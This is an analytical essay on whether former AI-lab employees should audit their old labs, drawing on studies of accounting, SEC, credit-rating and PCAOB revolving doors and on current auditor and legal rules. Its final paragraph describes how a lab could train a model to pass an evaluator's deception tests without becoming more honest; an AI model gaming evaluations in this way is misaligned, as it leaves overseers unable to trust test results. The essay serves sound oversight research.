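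The other two experiments are closer to the situation of someone who has changed sides. In the second, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents first advised the person they represented. Each then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it came close to the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, so paying them for accuracy did not remove their bias toward the side they had advised.

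The researchers varied how they paid the agents, but this had no significant effect on the private estimates. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, they varied how well the agents knew the person they represented. Some never met that person, while others spent a few minutes talking about their home towns and hobbies. The estimates were again biased, with no significant difference between the groups.

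A few minutes of conversation is nothing like years of friendship, so this is weak evidence about loyalty. But it suggests that arguing for one side is enough to bias someone, whether or not she likes the people on it. If so, a former employee would still be biased toward her old lab even if she held a grudge against it.

It is hard to know how well this applies to AI auditing. The agents changed roles within a single session, whereas a former employee usually has months to become more detached. On the other hand, the agents had spent less than a day defending the value of a fictional company, while a former employee may have spent years defending her lab's tests to colleagues, journalists and friends.

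The agents also had little idea how biased they were. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. Asking a former employee whether she can be impartial about her old lab is therefore unlikely to reveal much, even if she answers sincerely.

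Disclosing her past to readers may not solve the problem either. The 2006 paper cites research in which advisers were sometimes more willing to give biased advice once the person they were advising knew about their conflict of interest, and people who received such advice found it hard to discount. This is an argument for taking her off the audit altogether.

In accounting, one critic of this reasoning, Nelson, thought that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. AI audits present much the same choice between acting now and waiting, because the data hardly exist yet.

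### How an insider can miss the same flaws as the lab

An auditor who is very good at finding flaws can still add little if she mainly finds ones the lab has already found. Suppose a lab and a former employee each have a 0.2 probability of missing any given flaw in the lab's model. If their misses were unrelated, the probability that both would miss the flaw would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

But she learned to test models at that lab, so suppose that their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that the misses were unrelated, and a correlation of 1 that she and the lab always missed the same flaws. If *a* and *b* are the two probabilities of a miss and *r* is the correlation, then

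P(both miss) = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, the square root is 0.16, and the probability that they both miss the flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

If an outsider replaces her who misses half of all flaws, but independently of the lab, then the lab and the outsider both miss a given flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Although the outsider is a far worse tester overall, fewer flaws get past the lab and the outsider than past the lab and the former employee, because the outsider misses only 50% of the flaws that the lab misses, while the former employee misses 60%.

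The two auditors are equally useful when the former employee's misses have a correlation of 0.375 with the lab's. Below that, she is the better choice. The result also depends on the outsider's competence. If the outsider missed 70% of flaws, 14% would get past both the lab and the outsider, compared with 12% for the lab and the former employee.

Using both auditors is better than using either alone. If the outsider's misses are unrelated to the former employee's and the lab's, the probability that all three miss the flaw is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. This seems to favor keeping her on the team with an outsider, provided the outsider really works independently. If the former employee decides where the team looks, or assures everyone that a strange log entry is normal, the outsider will start to miss what she misses. If she is kept off the audit, the outsiders could still interview her about the lab's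 records, as they might any other former employee, and make the judgements themselves.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI audits, and doing so would be difficult. Flaws that both the lab and the auditor missed stay hidden until something goes wrong, and often even after that. Labs don't publish what their own tests failed to catch. There have also been few audits, and they have differed in the questions they covered and the access they had, so researchers can't easily compare auditors.

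Testing both kinds of auditor on flaws the lab already knew about would be misleading. With the numbers above, the former employee would find 90% of those flaws and the outsider 50%, even though the outsider is better at finding flaws the lab missed. A fairer experiment would plant flaws in a model and have the lab, its former employees and outsiders look for them separately. Only the flaws the lab missed would count, and it would take several hundred of those to reliably tell a miss rate of 60% from one of 50%. Whoever planted the flaws would also have to think of ones that people in the field don't normally look for.

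### Do outsiders share the assumptions anyway?

One objection is that evaluators who never worked at a lab aren't really independent either. People who evaluate frontier models read the same papers as lab staff, go to the same conferences and worry about the same dangers, such as scheming and sabotage. If they already share the labs' assumptions, an auditor that excludes former lab employees would lose those employees' expertise and gain very little. An article in The Conversation makes a similar point about banking, where supervisors and bankers have to work so closely together that they belong to one "financial class" and some cultural capture is almost inevitable.

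*The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015) reports two experiments with auditors who had no history with the client. Those who shared the client's values agreed more with its preferred accounting, unless something had made them more conscious of their identity as professionals. An evaluator who has never worked at Anthropic but thinks it is the most responsible lab could be biased in the same way.

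The objection also seriously weakens the calculation. If the outsider's misses have a correlation of just 0.1 with the lab's, the probability that both miss the flaw rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the same as for the former employee. At a correlation of 0.2 it is 0.14, and the former employee is the better auditor. So even a slight overlap in assumptions is enough to remove the outsider's advantage, and in a field this small the overlap is probably larger.

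Adding an outsider to the audit is much safer than replacing the former employee with one. With a correlation of 0.1, the outsider misses 60% of the flaws that the lab missed. If the former employee and the outsider don't otherwise tend to miss the same things, a flaw gets past the lab and both auditors with probability 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072, compared with 0.12 without the outsider.

Excluding former employees also wouldn't keep all of a lab's assumptions out of an audit. METR's team had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's training left that model with blind spots, the investigators may have inherited some of them, regardless of where they used to work.

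I think this objection is mostly right about shared assumptions, but it doesn't apply to the other two problems. An evaluator who moves in the same circles as OpenAI's staff hasn't approved OpenAI's tests. She may know a few people there, but she hasn't spent years on a team with them. What staff regard as normal also differs between labs, so a newcomer is more likely to ask about a message board that everybody at the company has stopped noticing.

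If the whole field shares the same assumptions, auditors need to recruit from outside it. Kwak suggests drawing regulators from more varied backgrounds and assigning someone inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied audits in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They note that audits of governance and security are already well established in other industries, and suggest that private auditors could do these audits for AI under public oversight. Someone who has spent a career checking whether airlines follow their own procedures could probably learn to check whether a lab followed its release policy.

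She would be much less useful for testing the models. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, because those bodies tend to be more independent than auditors the company selects. But public bodies need technical experts too, and the UK AI Security Institute has filled senior posts with people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Bauer's result suggests a less restrictive remedy: reminding auditors of their professional identity. This may work less well in AI. Accountants have exams, licences and a code of ethics, and they can lose their right to practise. Most AI evaluators have nothing like that. An evaluator reminded of her professional identity might well think of herself as an AI researcher, like the people she is auditing.

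Even an independent auditor needs people to listen to her. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. Kwak recounts that the Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and that the Fed didn't change its policy. If an auditor from another industry raises an unfamiliar danger, her own team may likewise criticise and ignore her, particularly if former lab staff run it.

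A rule based on the old employer is also a crude way to identify conflicts of interest. It would keep Tom Cunningham off an audit of OpenAI's monitoring, although he did economic research there and had no obvious reason to defend the monitoring. It would have kept Beth Barnes off the testing of GPT-4, and nobody knows whether that would have made the testing better or worse. It would also miss some cases of self-review, because labs borrow each other's methods. If OpenAI had adopted a sabotage test that a researcher designed at Anthropic, the rule would bar her from auditing Anthropic but let her judge her own test at OpenAI.

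## The case for hiring former lab staff under restrictions

An auditor could let a former lab employee work on audits of her old lab but limit what she does and how soon she starts. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, hopes outside assessments will "add robust methodological independence, and supplement expertise" (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). People who favour restrictions think an auditor can get most of the expertise without giving up much independence.

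### What Brundage and colleagues propose

Brundage and colleagues have the most developed version of this position. They want cooling-off periods "in both directions", so that people would wait before moving from a lab to an audit role or back. They argue that waiting periods reduce bias from familiarity and self-interest. An auditor who can't join the lab for some time has less reason to please it now, and a former employee who has to wait will probably be less attached to her old team when she starts auditing.

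They don't suggest how long anyone should wait, and they leave some doubt about which audits the wait would cover. Their summary refers to moves between "industry and audit roles", which could stop a former OpenAI employee from auditing Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The fuller version refers to people who move between an auditing organisation and a company it audits, which would stop her only from auditing OpenAI. The second reading makes more sense, because her friendships and past work are at OpenAI.

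They also propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. The disclosure experiments described earlier suggest that readers find it hard to discount a biased opinion even when they know about the bias. But whoever assembles the audit team could check a register before assigning tasks, and an oversight body could use it to see whether one organisation kept sending people back to their old employers. Each entry would have to include what the person worked on, because "Formerly of OpenAI" describes both Tom Cunningham, who did economic research there, and an engineer who built the monitoring system.

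Brundage and colleagues accept that the field may be too small for strict rules. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let recent lab employees join an audit as subcontractors "with a very specific technical remit", with someone else as lead auditor. The audit organisation would have to justify any departure from the usual safeguards and disclose it prominently.

The difficulty with this exception is that the audit organisation would at first decide for itself whether its own hire qualifies. It has already hired the former employee, and it can easily persuade itself that nobody else could do the work. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Such a body could reject weak justifications. Until one exists, only readers of the report can object, after the audit has finished.

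Brundage and his co-authors have an interest in keeping the field open to people like themselves, but the waiting periods they recommend would restrict some of them. Brundage had left OpenAI 15 months before the paper came out, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although not every author endorses every claim.

### What a narrow remit would involve

In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a former OpenAI engineer working as a subcontractor could have helped METR's team write its requests for transcripts. She could also have explained unfamiliar log entries, preferably in writing so that a colleague could check her explanations against the records.

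Choosing which transcripts to read would have given her much more influence. The first transcripts OpenAI's staff picked left out most of the agents' activity, and a subcontractor could accidentally leave a similar gap, especially if she skipped things that had seemed normal when she worked there. It would be safer for her to list everywhere relevant records might be and for the lead auditor to draw the sample.

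A narrow remit also has a drawback. Brundage and colleagues warn that if an audit's scope is too narrow, a company can meet its commitments in form but not in substance, and they want auditors to be free to change the scope when they find something important. A former employee may be the first to notice that something outside her remit looks wrong. She should be able to report it to the lead auditor, who can then decide whether to pursue it.

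The biggest gap in the proposal is that it restricts a recent employee's authority but not which systems she examines. Someone who built a lab's monitoring system would be the obvious person to examine it, but she would be judging her own work. Brundage and colleagues defend their safeguards as a way to reduce familiarity and self-interest, and don't discuss self-review in this context. An auditor adopting their proposal would need to add a rule that a former employee can explain a system she built but can't assess it.

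### Could the lead auditor be a front?

Brundage and colleagues concede that a lead auditor could evade the rule by acting as a "front" for the subcontractor, putting his name on the report while the subcontractor does all the real work. They don't consider this objection decisive, because the same thing could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules. They also suggest that lead auditors should sign their findings.

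The first reply overlooks that the restriction creates a reason to use a front. Without it, the former employee could simply lead the audit. Some of the partnerships that Brundage and colleagues recommend, in which large professional services firms work with specialist AI organisations, could make fronts more likely, because a partner at an accounting firm might be unable to tell whether a specialist had misread a training log.

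Supporters of signatures cite Carcello and Li (2013), who found that audit quality and fees both rose after Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name. Partners probably took more care when their names were on the reports. But those partners were qualified accountants who knew how to check their teams' work. Signing could make the lead auditor of an AI lab more anxious about being wrong without making them any better at finding mistakes.

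The calculation in the previous section gives a rough idea of what is at stake. There, adding an independent outsider to the audit cut the probability that everyone missed a flaw from 0.12 to 0.06. Now suppose that the outsider leads the audit but independently checks only a fraction *c* of the audit and accepts the former employee's view of the rest. The probability becomes

P(all miss) = 0.12 × (1 − 0.5*c*)

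If he checks a fifth of the audit, the figure is 0.108, barely better than if she had worked alone, and his signature would not show how much he had checked.

Brundage and colleagues make two other recommendations that might do more to prevent this than signatures would. They want auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach and verify the results. They also suggest that auditors pre-register their tests by writing down the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. If the lead auditor had to write these down himself, he would need to understand the tests. A second auditor could then repeat part of the work without the former employee's help. If the second auditor got a different answer or couldn't follow the team's reasoning, that would be a good sign that the lead auditor had depended on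 her too much.

### What auditors require of themselves

AI auditors already have some rules of their own, though they have published more about money than about past jobs.

METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest "where possible" and to disclosing any that remain in its reports on companies. In principle, this covers conflicts arising from a former job. METR could take a former OpenAI employee off an audit of OpenAI, give her a smaller role, or leave her in place and disclose her former job. Its public summary doesn't mention former employers, recusal or a waiting period, and leaves the details to a longer policy, so readers of the summary alone can't predict which option METR would choose.

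Apollo's commitment on recusal is firmer but covers less. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits it to recusing anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. Apollo also refuses work where the pay depends on the result. Unlike METR, it generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, but it won't take other grants or investments from them. The norms include no rule about former employers, no waiting period and no commitment to tell readers about conflicts. Apollo describes them as only "some details" of its internal policy, so it may have other, unpublished rules.

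Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which Apollo added in the autumn of 2026, as a framework built around specific claims and public reports. This approach would suit restrictions on former employees quite well. If an audit consists of separate claims, a former employee can recuse herself from those about her own work and help with the others, and the auditors can use the public report to explain which ones she worked on.

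The AI Evaluator Forum promotes common terms for agreements between evaluators and developers. Its shared standard, AEF-1, is titled *Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations* (2025). Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the first author, and Barnes and Brundage are among the many others. Brundage and colleagues call AEF-1 the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. They say it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results. A recent job at the developer would presumably count as a potential conflict. For cooling-off periods, however, they cite older kinds of auditing rather than AEF-1.

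METR promises disclosure but hasn't publicly said when it would recuse someone, while Apollo promises recusal only for financial interests. An auditor could adopt both commitments and still assign a former lab employee to assess her own work, as long as she had no shares in the lab and the report mentioned her old job.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the authorities on general-purpose AI. Under Article 68, which has applied since August 2025, members must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models" and publicly declare their interests. Any outside experts the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same independence requirement.

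The condition covers every provider, not only the one whose model is under examination, so a current Anthropic employee couldn't evaluate an OpenAI model for the Commission. But Article 68 has no separate rule for former employees and sets no waiting period. Someone who resigned last month might argue that she is now independent, and the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree, with some exceptions, to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models. The Code sets no waiting period for evaluators who used to work at the company. One exception applies when a company has searched early and still can't find a suitable evaluator, so a very strict definition of independence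 could be counterproductive. If nearly everyone with the right skills had recently worked at a lab, banning such people might let companies use this exception to go without an outside evaluator.

New York City has a much clearer rule, although it applies to a different kind of AI. Since 2023 the city has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias. An auditor doesn't count as independent if he or she "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool, and the word "was" means the restriction never expires. The rules also exclude anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or who has a direct financial interest in either.

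Under the rule, a former employee of the vendor who never worked on the tool and has no such interest can audit it as soon as she has left. The rule therefore addresses self-review but largely ignores friendships. A cooling-off period gives friendships time to fade, but it eventually lets people assess their own work.

### An engineer eight months after leaving

Suppose an engineer left a lab eight months ago, and an audit organisation proposes her for an audit of a training run she helped design. She has sold all her shares in the lab. The rules above would treat her in quite different ways.

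| Rule | What she could do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Work as a subcontractor if the cooling-off period is longer than eight months; possibly lead the audit if it is shorter | The organisation justifies and discloses any exception |
| METR's public commitment | Possibly take any role | METR reduces the conflict where possible and discloses the rest |
| Apollo Research's published norms | Take any role | She has no financial interest in the lab |
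| AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it | Take part | The evaluator discloses potential conflicts |
| EU AI Act, for experts the Commission appoints | Take part if the Commission considers her independent | She shows that she is independent of every provider |
| EU Code of Practice | Take part if she counts as a qualified independent external evaluator | No waiting period |
| New York City's rule, if it covered frontier models | Nothing as an auditor of that model | The restriction is permanent |

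The lab might also have a say, since OpenAI's November agreements let it approve the members of Transluce's team.

Audits like this may soon become more common. Apollo Research argues on its blog that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for outsiders to examine the later stages of a frontier model's training before the model is released. They could look at intermediate checkpoints, records of what the model did during training, the tasks and rewards the developer gave it, the example answers it learned from, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

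If the engineer designed the rewards, she would know why the team chose them and which alternatives it rejected, and the auditors should ask her about this. But she shouldn't decide whether the rewards encouraged the model to deceive people, because if they did, she helped cause the problem. She also shouldn't judge how the lab responded to warning signs if she was among those who received them.

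She could help find the checkpoints, and perhaps assess the example answers if another team wrote them. The records of the model's behaviour are harder to separate from her own work, because her rewards partly shaped how the model behaved. If it learned to cheat on a task, someone has to decide whether to blame the task, the reward or an earlier stage of training, and she has an interest in the answer. Once the auditors exclude everything that depends on the rewards, there may not be much left for her to assess.

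A longer wait wouldn't solve this, because even after two years, when she might hardly know anyone at the lab, the auditors would still be asking whether her rewards were a mistake. For this run, the New York approach works better than a cooling-off period. The auditors could interview her at length, ask her which records to request, and have her correct factual mistakes in their description of the system. They would make the judgements themselves and explain her part in the report.

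The case for using her is much stronger if the lab has since started a new run with rewards that another team designed from scratch. She would still know how the lab stores its records and which shortcuts its engineers tend to take, and she wouldn't be assessing her own design. The main remaining concern would be her friendships, which may not have faded after eight months. She could reasonably work on that audit as a subcontractor, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, with a lead auditor who had never worked at the lab and knew enough to disagree with her.

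## Whether a past or prospective job makes overseers lenient

The case for restrictions assumes that a former employee would go easier on her old lab than someone else would. The experiments described earlier make this plausible, but their participants were only playing or imagining a role. Studies of regulators offer better evidence. Regulators have long hired people from the industries they oversee and lost staff to them, and researchers have compared these employees' work with that of their colleagues.

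Most audit research looks at auditors who joined their clients rather than people who came from them. Similarly, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, who study bankers who become bank supervisors, note that earlier work on banks dealt almost entirely with supervisors who wanted jobs at banks. A study of American accountants and a survey of Dutch financial supervisors are more useful here because many of the people in them had left an industry to oversee it.

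### Accountants who joined the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, employs accountants to review companies' financial statements. These reviewers send a company written comments and can press it to correct mistakes. An outside audit firm, usually one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), has already checked the statements. Most of the SEC's reviewers used to work at one of these four firms, so they often review statements that their old firm approved.

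In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) used freedom of information requests to trace the careers of more than 250 of these accountants, and then examined over 19,000 reviews. To measure leniency, they looked at statements that companies later had to correct, which contained mistakes a reviewer could have caught. Review teams with a member from the company's own audit firm were about 30% less likely to catch the error. These teams asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and when they did ask, the company was less likely to correct anything. They also pushed back less on companies' answers.

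The gap looks even wider in McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which describes the version of the study published in *The Accounting Review*. Teams with a tie to the audit firm caught 16% to 19% of the errors, depending on their size, which is 41% to 50% lower than the 32% caught by other teams. The earlier figure of 30% may adjust for differences between the companies under review, which a simple comparison of rates would not.

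The audit firm had already missed all these errors. Teams with a tie missed 81% to 84% of them, and teams without one missed 68%. These figures show how often former insiders miss what their old colleagues missed, which nobody seems to have measured for AI.

The earlier calculation assumed a correlation of 0.5 between a lab's misses and those of its former employee. The accounting figures suggest a lower one. Suppose that the audit firms missed a fifth of all errors, as the lab did in that example, that teams without a tie missed errors independently of the firm, and that the two kinds of team were equally good in other respects. Taking the middle of the range, 82.5%, and rearranging the earlier formula gives

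*r* = (0.825 − 0.68) / √(0.68 × 0.32 × 0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 0.16

The fifth is a guess. If the firms missed half of all errors, the correlation would be about 0.31.

A correlation of 0.16 would justify choosing an auditor with no tie to the lab over an equally skilled former employee. It would not justify replacing a skilled former employee with an outsider who misses half of all flaws, because in the earlier example the outsider became the better choice only above 0.375. The SEC could find skilled reviewers with no such tie quite easily, because 76% of its reviewers had a connection to some Big Four firm, and a former Deloitte accountant could review a company that KPMG had audited. Similarly, a former Anthropic employee could audit OpenAI. The study is therefore the best support so far for the position that former staff should audit any lab except their own.

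The SEC evidence is less encouraging about mixed teams. The earlier calculation suggested that an outsider would catch much of what a former employee missed, provided the outsider worked independently. Some of the SEC teams with a tie presumably also had members without one, yet teams with a tie still did worse. Perhaps the other members deferred to the colleague who knew the audit firm, or that colleague happened to handle the part of the accounts that contained the error.

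The leniency was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to weaken. It was also weaker among people who had worked somewhere else between leaving the audit firm and joining the SEC. Toynbee suspects that reviewers were unaware of their leniency, which fits the experiments in which people badly underestimated their own bias.

The comparison with AI auditing is imperfect. These reviewers judged companies whose accounts their old employer had approved, not the employer itself. A closer equivalent would be a former OpenAI employee who audits a company that relies on OpenAI's safety tests. Auditing a former employer directly would probably have a stronger effect. On the other hand, the SEC's accountants do many routine reviews, and a busy reviewer probably relies more on trust than an auditor who spends four months on one lab. Some reviewers may also have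 hoped to return to the Big Four, in which case the study partly measures the effect of a future job.

### Supervisors who came from the financial sector

In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) asked why people from an industry might supervise it less well. They sent an anonymous survey to supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority. About half of Dutch supervisors come from the financial industry, and the average respondent had spent 4.9 years in it. Respondents answered questions such as whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult and whether they said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it.

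Supervisors who had spent longer in the sector identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so time in the sector accounted for about 3% of the variation in identification. Supervisors who identified more with the sector rated their own performance lower. The coefficient from time in the sector to identification was 0.18, and the coefficient from identification to self-rated performance was −0.18. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about −0.03 for a past job through identification, which was statistically significant but tiny.

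The survey is also a poor measure of leniency. Because it was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not match the answers to anyone's actual supervision, so they asked people how their boss would rate them on things such as completing their assigned duties. A supervisor who had let a bank off lightly might think she had done her duties very well. These ratings correlated at only 0.17 with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported. The survey is decent evidence that people still identify with an industry after they leave it, but it only weakly supports the claim that this changes their decisions.

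Veltrop and de Haan also found that among supervisors who identified strongly with their profession, identifying with the financial sector made no significant difference to performance. This agrees with Bauer's experiments on auditors, though AI evaluators have less of a profession to identify with. They also found that supervisors identified with the sector just as much after many years in the job, whereas the SEC reviewers' leniency weakened over time. These findings may not conflict, because the Dutch survey measured attachment to a whole industry and the SEC study looked at ties to one firm. A former OpenAI employee may stop caring about OpenAI's reputation within a few years and still think of the labs as "we". If so, sending her to audit Anthropic would address the problem of her friendships at OpenAI but not her loyalty to the industry.

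A small amount of evidence points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) compared SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms with those who had not, and found no systematic difference in how tough the outcomes were across 195 lawyer-case pairings. But private lawyers are used to arguing for whoever hires them and have usually represented many clients, so someone who spent five years building one lab's safety tests is more like the accountants.

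### Two predictions about a future employer

An overseer may also have her next job in mind, and deHaan and colleagues explain how this could make her either lenient or strict. If companies hire former regulators for their connections and goodwill, a regulator who wants such a job has an incentive to avoid annoying those companies. Economists call this rent seeking. If companies hire former regulators for their expertise, she has an incentive to investigate aggressively, both to become more expert and to show how good she is. deHaan and colleagues call this the human capital hypothesis.

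Many people find it obvious that the prospect of a job makes overseers lenient, but this depends on what the company wants. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former member of Congress, who thought it contrary to human nature for someone to criticise a company and then hope that it would hire them. But a lab that needs someone to find flaws in its models before its rivals or the public do might well hire the evaluator who embarrassed it last year.

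deHaan and colleagues tested the predictions on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the period they studied, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

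SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ in how often criminal proceedings followed or the chief executive was charged. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. When the new firm was at the 75th percentile for such defence work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive.

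The best lawyers may get both better results and better job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and they point out that ability alone should have made every group of departing lawyers look tough, not only those who went to specialist firms. They also found a little evidence of leniency among the lawyers whose connections would have been most valuable. On some measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more lenient if they had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff.

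The study covers only cases that the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have persuaded colleagues not to bring a case, and that case would not appear in the data. An AI evaluator has the same opportunity when choosing which tests to run or which transcripts to read.

Another, more basic reason to doubt that the result carries over is that the SEC lawyers' future employers were law firms, whose clients were the defendants. A lawyer who soundly defeated a company in court may have impressed the firm that defended it, and perhaps given other companies a reason to hire that firm. But an evaluator who wants to work at OpenAI makes trouble for her prospective employer when she finds a serious flaw in one of its models.

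### Credit analysts in their last year

Credit rating agencies are a better comparison. Their analysts judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and sometimes leave to work for a company they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who made this move. A good rating from such an analyst may still be deserved. A growing company with healthy finances is more likely to be hiring, so analysts might go to companies with rising ratings without having rated them leniently.

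To separate leniency from real improvement in a company's finances, Cornaggia and colleagues compared the analyst's ratings with those other agencies gave the same company. If its finances had improved, all the ratings should have risen. They then checked whether the gap between the analyst's rating and the others changed before the analyst switched jobs. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

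The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. They didn't inflate the ratings of other companies they covered, so they had not become more lenient in general. Market measures of the companies' creditworthiness also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. This is the most direct support for the leniency prediction, because the analysts were judging the companies that later hired them.

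*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) gives mixed support to the other prediction. It linked the careers of analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, to their ratings of securitised finance (bonds made by bundling loans such as mortgages). The investment banks that arranged these bonds hired the more accurate analysts more often. ProMarket reports that, on average, analysts who moved were no worse at rating their future employers' securities than at rating others. In their last year at Moody's, however, their ratings of those securities got worse.

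The two studies suggest that career hopes affect analysts differently at different times. For most of her career, an analyst benefits from a reputation for accuracy because she doesn't know who will hire her. Once she has a particular employer in mind, she has a reason to please that employer. An AI evaluator could likewise be rigorous for years, then become lenient in the few months when she hopes to join a particular lab.

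Her colleagues would then find it hard to spot the problem, because she would need to be lenient only about the finding that could delay a launch. Her reports on other labs would be as good as ever, and even her reports on her future employer might be harsh about minor matters.

An evaluator of frontier models also has fewer possible employers than a credit analyst, who could choose among many banks. She audits most of the few labs that might hire her, so she might have a particular employer in mind from the start. But the labs compete hard for skilled researchers, so an evaluator with a strong reputation could probably annoy one lab and still get a job at another.

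AI auditors could copy a safeguard from credit rating agencies. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American agencies have had to disclose when an analyst goes to work for an organisation she helped rate, and to review the ratings she worked on. If an evaluator left METR for OpenAI, a colleague could recheck her last year of work on OpenAI's models. This costs little and doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs, although it would come too late for a model that OpenAI had already released.

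### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

An auditor who joins the company she used to check may also take secrets with her. This can damage later audits even if she was fair as an auditor and her former colleagues still are.

The best-known case involves the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects samples of American audit firms' work for deficiencies. KPMG hired PCAOB staff as part of an effort to learn in advance which audits the board would inspect. In January 2018 federal prosecutors charged six accountants with conspiracy. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the scheme led to several convictions and a $50 million fine for KPMG.

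The lists were valuable because they let a firm repair the audits that inspectors were going to check. Suppose a firm does 100 audits, 20 of which have serious flaws, and the inspectors choose ten at random. They should find about two flawed audits and correctly conclude that about a fifth of the firm's work is bad. If the firm knows which ten they will choose, it can repair those two. Even fully independent inspectors would then find nothing wrong and falsely conclude that the firm's work is sound, though 18 flawed audits remain.

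KPMG's leaders also got information from the PCAOB without hiring anyone. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* describes low-profile meetings with one or two PCAOB board members that gave KPMG's leaders a preview of the questions the full board would ask. POGO also reviewed LinkedIn profiles in November 2019 and found that more than 40% of PCAOB employees appeared to have worked for a Big Four firm.

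Most hiring from the PCAOB may be much more innocent. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, asked whether audit firms hire the regulator's staff after bad inspections, and whether this helps the firms. According to *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, UNC Kenan-Flagler's 2019 account of their working paper, they identified 104 people who had worked on inspections at the PCAOB and then took senior jobs at one of the 11 largest audit firms, and collected data on 2,361 inspections.

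Firms typically hired one person from the PCAOB in the 18 months after an inspection. A firm with about 16 deficiencies, rather than the average of about nine, hired roughly one more. Firms that hired from the PCAOB had fewer deficiencies afterward.

The improvement tended to appear in the year after the hire, which suggested to the researchers that the new staff had taught their colleagues to do better audits. Teaching would take time to have an effect, while a leaked list could help at once and would soon go out of date. Firms that hired people from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, who knew the accounting rules but not the inspections, did not improve in the same way. Hendricks and colleagues could not rule out that former PCAOB staff later got confidential information from friends who still worked there.

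Better inspection results are also ambiguous, because the new hires may have taught the firm to do better audits or only to do the kind of audit that inspectors like. Similarly, an evaluator who joins a lab could help it make safer models or just models that pass her old employer's tests.

The second possibility may be a greater danger in AI than in accounting. An inspector can easily choose a different sample of audits next year, but a good test of whether a model will deceive its users may take months to build. An evaluator who joins a lab knows the scenarios, the scoring and roughly how many transcripts her old team has time to read. Even without handing over a file, she might help design training tasks that unintentionally resemble the tests. The model would then do well on the tests without being any more honest elsewhere.

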